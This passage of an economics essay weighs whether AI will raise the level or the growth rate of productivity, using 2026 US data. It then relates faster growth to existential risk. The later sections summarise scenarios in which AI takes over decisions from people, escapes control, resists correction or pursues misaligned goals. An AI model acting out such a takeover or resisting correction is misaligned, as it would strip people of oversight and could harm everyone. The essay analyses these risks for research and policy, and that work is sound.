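Regulation was the objection they took most seriously. They replied that stopping the growth would take lasting cooperation among nearly all countries, while the rewards for not cooperating rose and the cost of training AI fell. A rough calculation supports them. If a country with 5 percent of world output grew by 30 percent a year while the other countries grew by 2 percent, it would produce half of the world's output after about twelve years. But that country would need chips, minerals and customers from the others, and twelve years is most of the period that Moll and Imas have in mind. National rules on medicine or construction could also slow domestic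 growth for a long time without any treaty.

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that critics who cite limits on land, energy and other physical inputs rarely say how tight those limits would be. The ceiling formula gives a rough estimate. If everything else became free while natural resources, with at most 5 percent of income, stayed fixed, output would rise at least 20-fold with σ at 0.5 but perhaps only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. The small share is therefore weak evidence that resources wouldn't limit growth much, because it would grow as resources became the scarce input. Resources aren't quite fixed, though, since solar farms and new mines can expand the supply, and machines would help build them.

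Their weakest reply is to the objection that people want some work to be done by other people. They wrote that those who raise this objection often fail to take seriously AI that can do anything a human worker can. But customers may want a human even if a machine does the work just as well. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that machines can already pour coffee well, yet baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour because richer customers will pay for a human to do it. If people spent most of their income on such services, measured growth would fall toward the rate at which those services improve, however capable AI became. Nobody knows how strong this preference would be if the human version cost a hundred times as much as the machine version.

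### What bottlenecks delay and what they prevent

Many bottlenecks only delay growth, spreading a given gain over more years without making it smaller. These include slow adoption, a shortage of robots, cautious investors and most regulation. Self-driving cars, for example, needed more than twenty years after their first big success in a 2005 desert race, but engineers could solve the remaining problems.

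A bottleneck keeps faster growth from lasting only if it is permanent. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at those tasks. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. But if AI continues the historical trend in automation, growth in the two cases is indistinguishable for 75 years.

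Growth can also be explosive for a while even if output has a permanent ceiling. With σ at 0.3, making 95 percent of tasks free would raise output 3.6-fold. If that took five years, growth would average about 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, even though the gain would be only a level effect. If bottlenecks spread the same gain over 29 years, growth would average about 4.5 percent a year, in the middle of Moll and Imas's range.

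## Telling the two effects apart in the data

The United States has already had one technology boom that many people mistook for a lasting rise in the growth rate. In the mid-1990s, as businesses bought computers and connected them to the internet, output per hour began to grow faster, and the boom lasted roughly a decade. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, puts growth at about 1.5 percent a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, about 3 percent during the boom and about 1.5 percent again afterward. John Williams heads the New York branch of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank.

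Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, a publication of the San Francisco Fed, compares the boom with what followed:

| Annual growth, US business | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Nine years of growth at 3.3 percent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 17 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its old rate, so the boom looks like a level effect of about that size. A forecaster who had extended the 3.3 percent rate from 2004 to 2022 would have overestimated productivity by 37 percent.

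### Why it takes so long to be sure

Economists usually recognise a change in productivity growth years after it happens. According to Williams, growth slowed in the early 1970s, but the president's Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of the trend only gradually and made its biggest cut in 1979. Professional forecasters also recognised the start and end of the internet boom several years late.

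The two effects are hard to tell apart mainly because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. It has ranged from −2 to 7 percent in a single year, around an average of just over 2. If growth typically strays from its trend by 1.5 percentage points in any one year, and each year's deviation is independent of the last, it takes nine years of data to estimate the trend to within one point either way. By the time an economist could be confident that AI had added a point to growth, a level effect that took ten years to spread would have nearly stopped adding to growth.

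The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy is in a period of high productivity growth. With data through 2025, the estimate is 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. With data ending in 1997, when the internet boom was well under way, the probabilities were rising but inconclusive, and the one based on output per hour was again higher.

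That similarity is mildly encouraging for people who expect a boom. But the model only sorts the past into periods of high and low growth, and the last high-growth period ended after about a decade. A level effect would also raise growth during adoption, so even a 100 percent probability of being in a high-growth period wouldn't rule one out.

The best evidence of a growth-rate effect would be TFP growth that stayed high after AI had stopped spreading to new users and new tasks. Nobody can run that test yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

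### American productivity in 2026

According to official figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. The first estimate had been 3.6 percent. Over the year to that quarter, growth was 2.4 percent.

Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in 2007–2019 and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The recent pickup has therefore brought growth back to normal after an unusually weak period.

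*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by geekway, describes a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson, who helped produce the "Level" and "Level+Growth" projections, bet that productivity growth would average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. Given the average so far, growth of less than 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade would be enough for him to win. The bet covers only one decade, so winning it wouldn't show that the faster growth will last.

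TFP growth has been weaker. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports growth of 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Growth averaged 1.0 percent a year in 2019–2025, compared with 0.6 percent in 2007–2019 and 1.3 percent in 2000–2007.

Besides buying more equipment, firms can raise output per hour by using their existing workers and machines more intensively, which economists call higher utilization. Higher utilization can also raise ordinary TFP figures. Li calculates that investment and utilization together accounted for 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of annual growth since 2023, nearly double their contribution in 2005–2022.

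The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) corrects TFP for utilization every quarter. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, TFP rose by 1.1 percent before the correction and fell by 0.42 percent after it. Three months earlier, the corrected figure was a rise of 0.07 percent. The think tank CSIS used that figure in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* to argue that the apparent technology boom disappears once utilization is taken into account.

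These quarterly figures are too noisy to rule out a boom. The corrected annual rate was 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and −2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026, though technology did not get worse in between. The longer averages are more reliable, and they show output per hour growing quickly and TFP growing slowly. The same gap appeared in 1996, when firms were investing heavily in computers but had not yet seen the full gains. It would also appear if firms invested heavily in a technology that never raised productivity.

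### How much of the pickup comes from AI

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far, though they expect large and persistent effects eventually. They think the recent pickup in growth "likely reflects factors that predated" the spread of generative AI. The timing supports them, because the faster average since 2019 includes three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The paper came out in November 2026, but they did most of the analysis in June, when AI was less capable and fewer firms used it.

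Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than a tenth of a point a year (quoted in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, rather than the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

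If AI were behind the pickup, the industries that use it most should have sped up most. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI use explains little of the overall pickup. A few industries account for most of the gains.
- EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, also finds a positive relationship, but it could be due to chance.
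- Li finds that professional services, a heavy user of AI, now contribute more to growth than before the pandemic. Information, finance and education use AI heavily too, but their contributions have not grown faster.
- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

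The last two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they use different measures and cover different periods, and an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its productivity.

A strong link between AI use and productivity would show that AI was causing the pickup in productivity growth, but not that the faster growth would last. The computer industry and the firms that bought its products caused much of the last productivity boom, but it still ended in the mid-2000s.

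### The productivity J-curve

Some economists reply that the gains exist but don't show up in the statistics yet. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their data. Statisticians count the hours that people spend on this but mostly don't count what they create, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

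Suppose 100 clerks process 100 claims an hour, and the firm assigns five of them to redesign the work around AI. The firm now processes 95 claims an hour with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The redesign then makes everyone 10 percent more productive, the five clerks return to their old jobs, and the firm processes 110 claims an hour. Measured productivity has risen 16 percent from its low point, although the true gain is 10 percent.

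The J-curve therefore makes a level effect harder to recognise. At first the technology seems to have no effect, and later it seems to produce faster growth than it really does. A sharp rise in productivity over the next few years could be partly a rebound from the dip.

Furman thinks some firms are in the dip now. He says some companies have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, most barely use it, and perhaps 10 percent have worked it out and gained a lot. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) similarly predicts that the full gains will require time and complementary investment.

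Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would raise the level of American TFP in 2017 by about 16 percent. But hidden work lowers measured growth only while the amount of it is increasing. If 1 percent of all working hours goes to redesigning work around AI, measured productivity is 1 percent too low, but growth is lower only in the year the work begins. To lower growth by a percentage point every year, the redesign would have to take up another 1 percent of hours each year. So although the J-curve could easily hide a gain of a few percent, explosive growth would show up in measured productivity before long.

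The argument is also convenient because it predicts weak productivity figures. People who rely on it should say when they expect the upturn and how big they expect it to be.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity. He modelled an economy in which computers and software keep getting cheaper and can easily replace workers. In the model, firms use more and more of this information capital, so a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, and growth accelerates. Several statistics should then move together before growth becomes extreme.

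When Nordhaus checked American data, only two of his indicators, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, were moving toward the levels he associated with a singularity. At their recent pace, they would have taken about a century to reach those levels. The table updates his main production-side tests, mostly with BLS figures.

| Indicator | Expected before a singularity | Recent American data |
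|---|---|---|
| TFP growth | Keeps speeding up | 1.3% a year in 2000–07, 0.6% in 2007–19, 1.0% in 2019–25 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Labour's share was 52.7% in late 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Capital–output ratio (capital per unit of annual output) | Rises faster and faster | Up 0.7% a year in 2000–07, up 0.3% in 2007–19, down 0.1% in 2019–25 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Unclear; detailed figures stop in 2024, before much of the surge in data centres |
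| Real wages | Grow faster and faster | Hourly pay up 0.7% after inflation in the year to late 2026 |

Only capital's share of income clearly fits the predictions of Nordhaus's model. Labour's share is at a record low, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital, although some of it is taxes. Wage growth should speed up in the model because each remaining worker has more and more machines to work with, but hourly pay is growing much more slowly than output per hour.

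These tests are better at detecting a singularity than at distinguishing between ordinary level and growth-rate effects. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the capital–output ratio is 18 percent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI. A level effect would therefore make the economy pass the capital–output test for several years.

The tests could also miss a real growth-rate effect. If AI made research permanently faster but didn't change how work is divided between people and machines, capital's share of income would stay the same. The capital–output ratio would even fall slightly, because output would grow faster than the capital built up from past saving. If the economy fails Nordhaus's tests, that is therefore good evidence against an imminent singularity but weak evidence against an extra percentage point of growth.

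### Faster AI research

The strongest signs of acceleration come from inside the AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its AI agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to customers.

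A second sign is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the AI evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's records that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training, would have suggested a slowing decline.

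OpenAI's task figures suggest that research effort, an input to the idea production function, is rising quickly in one field. METR's calculation is closer to a measure of results, because it concerns how good the models are, but neither source measures TFP.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. If research speeds up because a company spends that much more on computing, part of the gain comes from using more inputs, and total factor productivity (TFP) excludes that part.

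Another difficulty is the size of the software industry, which is only about 2 percent of American GDP. Even if AI research made the whole industry's productivity grow 20 percentage points a year faster, national TFP growth would rise by 0.4 points. The gain would be much larger if better AI made other industries more productive, but firms in those industries would first have to adopt it, and the data from most of them show little effect so far. A fall in a model's loss also has no fixed economic value. It could make the model useful for work it couldn't do before, or make no difference to customers.

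Statisticians count research spending as investment and generally value research that a company does for itself at what it cost. A research boom therefore adds to measured GDP immediately, even if the research produces no discoveries, while its effect on TFP comes later, when firms use the discoveries.

Faster research with AI is still the best available reason to take a growth-rate effect seriously. Carollo and colleagues think AI already speeds up research in general, and cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question, and AI's use in studying proteins. Evidence of a lasting change would require the number of useful results researchers get from the same effort to keep rising year after year in many fields, not just rise once.

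### Real interest rates

Financial markets might show what people expect before productivity changes. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) to measure these expectations. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect to be dead. Either expectation reduces saving, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract it.

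A standard formula for the real interest rate, r, includes both motives:

r = ρ + δ + θ · g

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, δ (delta) is the chance of extinction they expect each year, and g is the growth they expect in consumption per person. The number θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. (In the formula for automated research, θ stood for something else.)

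Suppose ρ is 1 percent, θ is 1, people expect growth of 2 percent a year and nobody expects extinction. The real interest rate is then 3 percent. It rises to 4 percent if people come to expect 3 percent growth, or if they still expect 2 percent growth but also a 1 percent chance of extinction every year. An observer who sees only the interest rate can't tell which expectation changed.

Interest rates on loans of different lengths can help show which effect investors expect. If they expect a level effect to spread over ten years, real rates should be higher for those ten years only. If they expect a growth-rate effect, today's rate for lending between, say, years twenty and thirty should rise too. But a lasting risk of extinction would also raise that rate.

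Low long-term real rates are easier to interpret than high ones, because they suggest that investors expect neither very fast growth nor extinction. But investors can be wrong, and those who expect extinction have little reason to bet on it, since they would have little time to use the profits. Data centre spending and government borrowing can also push rates up even if expectations about the coming decades stay the same.

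Even if AI permanently raises productivity growth, interest rates might take years to rise. Williams describes simulations in which people at first treat faster productivity growth as mostly a one-time gain, as they have learned to do from past data. Permanently faster growth does raise real rates in the long run, but only as people slowly change their minds.

Recent news about interest rates is mostly unrelated to long-run growth. Li reports that in late summer 2026 investors expected the Fed to raise its main rate from about 3.6 percent to about 4.25 percent by mid-2027, with inflation at 3.7 percent. Because that rate is short-term and not adjusted for inflation, the expected rise gives almost no information about growth in the 2040s.

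### What each observation would favour

| Observation | Which effect it favours |
|---|---|
| Output per hour grows quickly but TFP doesn't, as in 2023–2026 | Neither yet; heavy investment and harder use of existing resources can explain it |
| TFP growth rises while AI is still spreading | Either |
| TFP growth falls back once AI use levels off | Level effect |
| TFP growth stays high for a decade after AI use levels off | Growth-rate effect |
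| Researchers in many fields keep getting more results from the same effort | Growth-rate effect |
| TFP growth, capital's share of income and the capital–output ratio all keep rising faster | Explosive growth |
| Real interest rates rise for the next ten years only | Level effect, or a temporary danger |
| Real interest rates rise for loans decades ahead | Growth-rate effect, or a lasting risk of extinction |

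## Why faster growth is linked to existential risk

A high long-term interest rate could mean that investors expect much faster growth or that they expect extinction, and many people who think about advanced AI believe it could bring either. These people usually regard a growth-rate effect as more dangerous than a level effect, for four reasons. AI that can permanently raise growth may also be able to escape human control. Faster discovery produces a larger number of dangerous technologies each year, and it leaves institutions and safety researchers less time to deal with each one. Larger gains also give countries and companies more reason to race to develop the technology.

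### Four lines on a chart

Wynne and Derr drew four possible futures on their Dallas Fed chart of American income per person:

- **Ordinary growth:** AI is the latest in a long series of technologies that keep income growing at about 1.9 percent a year.
- **A modest boost:** AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.
- **A benign singularity:** machines improve faster and faster until they can produce everything, and scarcity ends.
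- **Extinction:** machines overtake human intelligence, become malevolent and eventually wipe people out.

Wynne and Derr consider the modest boost more reasonable than either extreme, for which they see "little empirical evidence." They note that this is their own view, not the Bank's. The modest boost is a level effect of about 3 percent, worth a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. They took the 0.3 points from the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that goes up to 3 points.

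The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt that a benign singularity is close, because productivity should speed up before one. It is a weaker reason to discount extinction, which can happen only once and so could have no precedent in past income figures. The chart also omits an ordinary growth-rate effect, such as a lasting extra percentage point of growth. It shows extinction only as the bad version of a singularity, which makes danger look like a by-product of extreme growth.

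### The ability to invent and act alone

Jones (2023) wrote in *The A.I. Dilemma* that enormous gains and existential risk are correlated, and that the world in which AI greatly raises living standards is also the one that "seems most likely to pose existential risk". He states this in the introduction without deriving it. The paper, whose final version is Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, is mainly about how much risk would be worth accepting.

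The number and quality of human researchers limit growth, and AI removes that limit only if it can produce ideas itself. To do so, it must choose problems, plan experiments and act on the results with little supervision. A system that can do this could also pursue goals its developers did not intend, and the developers might be unable to stop it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, connect growth and danger more formally. They start from "transformative" AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They define a takeover as a situation in which such AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This could happen without violence. A company whose managers approve every decision may lose its customers to one whose AI acts at once, so owners have a reason to hand over control.

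In their account, slow human decisions are a bottleneck like any other. Growth can therefore explode only after a takeover, when it could approach the 20 to 30 percent a year at which computing power has historically grown. The chance of catastrophe is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI can't correct them when circumstances change or its first idea of what people need proves wrong. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, all four chances are 50 percent:

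| Outcome | Growth | Extinction risk from AI | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | Small to moderate rise | None | 50% |
| Transformative AI, but people stay in control | Faster, but no explosion | None | 25% |
| Takeover by AI with good goals that it can correct | Explosion | None | 6% |
| Takeover by AI whose goals are bad or go wrong later | May explode | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 19% |

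The overall chance of catastrophe is 19 percent, but it rises to 75 percent if a takeover occurs. This gap illustrates Jones's correlation, whose strength depends on p₃ and p₄. In another illustration, transformative AI is certain, a takeover is 80 percent likely, and p₃ and p₄ are only 10 percent each. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 15 percent, not much lower than before, but a takeover raises it only to 19 percent. Two people can therefore roughly agree on the overall chance of catastrophe and still disagree sharply about how closely it is tied to growth. Growiec and Prettner made up all these values to show how the formula works.

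The claim that growth can't explode while people remain in charge is probably too strong. A board could set an AI's goals and budget once a month and leave the rest to it. As in the earlier bottleneck example, growth could be explosive for about five years even if people kept the last 5 percent of tasks. Human control is harder to reconcile with explosive growth that lasts for decades, because the tasks people kept would then hold back everything else.

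### More dangerous inventions per year

The argument from faster discovery would apply even if AI always obeyed its owners. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the world comes close to accidental nuclear war more than once a year on average.

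The next century's inventions might include engineered pathogens, drone swarms and weapons that nobody has thought of yet. If a fixed share of inventions is dangerous, the number of dangerous ones rises in proportion to the total. If progress became ten times as fast, a world that used to face a new dangerous invention every twenty years would face one every two years.

An ordinary increase in the growth rate would add much less risk than a very large one. If discovery sped up in proportion to growth, a rise from 2 to 3 percent a year would bring a new danger about every 13 years instead of every 20. Plenty of growth also involves no discovery. Cheaper bookkeeping raises productivity without making weapons easier to build, and an economy in which machines build more machines could grow by 20 percent a year using existing designs.

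Faster discovery would also bring vaccines and other protections sooner, which could shorten people's exposure to each danger. More dangers per year therefore don't necessarily mean a higher total risk.

### Less time to respond

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people don't. They compare it to a century of normal technological change during which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

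In their compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier. Fixed schedules also slow institutions down. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the final trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

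Suppose a government always needs five years to write rules for a new technology. If progress becomes ten times as fast, fifty years' worth of inventions will arrive before the first rules. If it becomes only one and a half times as fast, as in the example of growth rising from 2 to 3 percent, seven and a half years' worth will arrive, which most governments could probably handle.

The shortage of time may be worst for research on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals compatible with human flourishing. Growiec and Prettner argue that researchers must solve it before AI first takes control, because it would then resist correction. Short timelines and competition between companies leave them few years to do so. AI could also speed up this research, and the industry's main plan is to have each generation of AI help align the next. Whether that gives people enough time depends on whether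 alignment research speeds up as much as other AI research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help with difficult decisions, though people would still have to understand and approve them. They say they are not arguing that rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate.

### A bigger prize

A race for AI could be dangerous because spending less on safety may be the fastest way to build it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when countries would spend less on safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

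Two countries are trying to build AGI, and each can hurry or be cautious. The winner gains A, while the loser gains a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If either country hurries, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one hurries, the cautious one wins with probability x, which is less than a half.

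When its rival is cautious, a country can expect 0.5A + 0.5B from being cautious too. From hurrying it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Hurrying is therefore better if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.2, the winner gains 100 and the loser gains 40. Each country will hurry if c is below 18. If AGI is worth 50 more to both countries, the threshold is still 18, but if only the winner gets the extra 50, it rises to 33. So a larger prize makes a race more attractive only if it widens the gap between winning and losing. Faster growth that spreads quickly to other countries might not widen that gap.

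When c is below the threshold, both countries hurry, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is above it, they can safely agree to be cautious, but they may still end up racing, because a country whose rival is already hurrying bears c whatever it does, and hurrying too doesn't add to that loss. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the real situation is closer to this second case, a problem of trust that countries can solve by cooperating. The model probably makes restraint look less useful than it is, because it assumes that two countries hurrying are no more dangerous than one.

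Companies face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies dividing limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. Beyond a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a company anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend on safety as well as speed.

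Faster growth could lead to war if it is uneven. If one small country's economy grew explosively and other countries' economies didn't, it could overtake them within about a decade, and its neighbours would have reason to act before then. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war, because it makes countries afraid of being overtaken. Rendall et al. also accept that faster growth might ease tensions and make scarcity a rarer cause of war.

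An AI race may not produce much growth. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a simple game between the United States and China. In the game, cooperation gives the highest growth, but both countries choose to sabotage each other.

### Growth from tools instead of agents

If fast growth always required AI that acts on its own, anyone who wanted the growth would have to accept the danger. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, another RAND report, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI can replace workers and researchers completely and make copies of itself. Tobias Sytsma simulated both a thousand times with different assumptions:

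| 2025–2045 | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, average of all runs | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Annual GDP growth, median run | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| GDP in 2045, average of all runs | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

A few extreme runs greatly raise the averages. The median gap between the two worlds is 2.6 percentage points a year, which would make the Agent World economy about two thirds larger by 2045, rather than three and a half times as large.

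Autonomy seems to matter most in research. In runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, they add little to growth. Where they make up more than 90 percent, Agent World's annual growth rate is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. This supports Jones's claim, since the largest gains come only when people have handed nearly all research to agents.

But much of the difference comes from Sytsma's assumptions. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive once, and the slow-growing number of researchers then limits progress. A one-time improvement like this raises only the level of productivity. Tools that kept taking over research tasks at a faster pace could raise the growth rate, even if people still did the rest.

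Some AI tools already speed up research but have no plans of their own and can't resist being switched off. Wynne and Derr mention one used in biology, the model for predicting protein structures that won two Google DeepMind researchers half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Tools like this might raise productivity growth by a percentage point or so with little risk of people losing control of AI. The risk of misuse would remain, since software that helps chemists design medicines could also help them design poisons.

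Agent World shows how strong the incentive to use agents would be, but not how dangerous they are, because Sytsma assumes that they reliably do what people want. In the median run, having agents start to self-replicate one year earlier is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Tool World would still be the better choice through 2045 if its extra safety were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma calls that threshold relatively modest, given the losses a catastrophe would cause.

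### Danger without growth

AI could also become dangerous while productivity hardly changes, because a single system or user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas raising national productivity requires millions of firms to use AI well. A small group that used AI to design a lethal virus would not noticeably raise GDP. Growiec and Prettner leave such misuse out of their formula and say that the total risk is therefore higher than they calculate.

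Regulation could weaken the link between growth and danger even further. If governments kept AI out of hospitals, courts and building sites but let companies keep improving it in their own laboratories, the economy would grow at its usual rate while AI became increasingly capable, until one system could escape. Someone who expects regulation to slow AI's economic effects should therefore expect less economic disruption before AI becomes dangerous, but not necessarily less danger.

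AI's abilities have already improved much faster than national productivity. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, while growth in US total factor productivity has stayed unremarkable.

AI could also cause a nuclear war without making people richer. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it will help a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would stop even superintelligent AI from finding these weapons. But a government might still use its weapons early in a crisis if it believed they were vulnerable. Weaker nuclear powers might also let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

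Slow growth is reassuring about a particular danger only if whatever limits growth also limits that danger. Without capable robots, for example, growth would be slower because AI couldn't replace people in the economy. AI would also have a practical reason to keep people alive, since it would need them to run power stations and chip factories. But a shortage of robots wouldn't stop a human group from making a virus that AI had designed.

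### Growth that benefits nobody

After an AI takeover, output could grow very fast while people gained nothing from it. In a simple growth model, the capital stock changes by

K̇ = Y − C − δK

where Y is output, C is what people consume and δK is the wear and tear on machines. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could put something else in the place of C. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, it wants paperclips. Machines would accumulate in exactly the same way and the economy could grow just as fast, but the AI would use all the energy and materials for paperclips and people would die.

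AI with goals closer to human ones could also cause disaster. Growiec and Prettner describe four further ways this might happen:

- AI provides only some of what people need. If nobody has told it to value fresh water or oxygen, it has no reason to spend resources on them.
- It counts something harmful as consumption, such as a new drug that people crave but that kills them.
- It underestimates the side effects of rapid growth. These could be physical, like pollution, or psychological, as people lose their sense of purpose in an automated world.
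- It stops working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner also quote the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who imagine a "production web" of companies that operate without people and no longer serve human values. Total output might keep rising for years while people's share of it shrank.

Even AI that tried to make people better off would have to decide what that meant. If it maximised total welfare, it might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it might prefer a very small population, which it could bring about by anything from birth control to killing. GDP growth wouldn't show which goal it was pursuing.

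### Growth itself or the capability behind it

The argument about loss of control depends on what AI can do. It would be just as strong if GDP never grew, and it wouldn't apply to growth from narrow tools. Very fast growth would still be a warning sign, because it would suggest that AI was doing nearly everything without people.

The argument about racing depends on what countries and companies expect to gain over their rivals. They could cut corners for years even if the gain never arrived, or turned out to be a large increase in the level of productivity rather than in its growth rate.

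Only the arguments about dangerous inventions and lack of time concern speed itself, and they apply even if discovery speeds up only temporarily. Suppose AI brought a century of progress in ten years and progress then returned to its old pace. With normal TFP growth of 1 percent a year, productivity would end up about 2.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been, then grow at the same rate as before. This is a level effect, yet it would put governments under far more pressure than a permanent rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is also a level effect.

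## How each effect changes the total risk over time

Faster growth can raise the danger in the coming decades and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because a society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous stage. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents this argument as a formal model, rebuilt from the one in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*.

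### Less time at each level

State risk is risk that persists for as long as a given level of technology lasts. A world with nuclear weapons faces some chance of nuclear war every year, whether or not anyone invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with this kind of risk and write the hazard rate as δ(A), which depends only on the level of technology, A. This rate can rise or fall as technology advances, because new technology includes both dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines.

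Adding up the hazard over time gives cumulative risk, X:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt

The chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). Technology passes through each level once on its way up, and a small rise dA takes a time of dA/Ȧ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Replacing dt with dA/Ȧ gives

X = ∫ (δ(A)/Ȧ) dA

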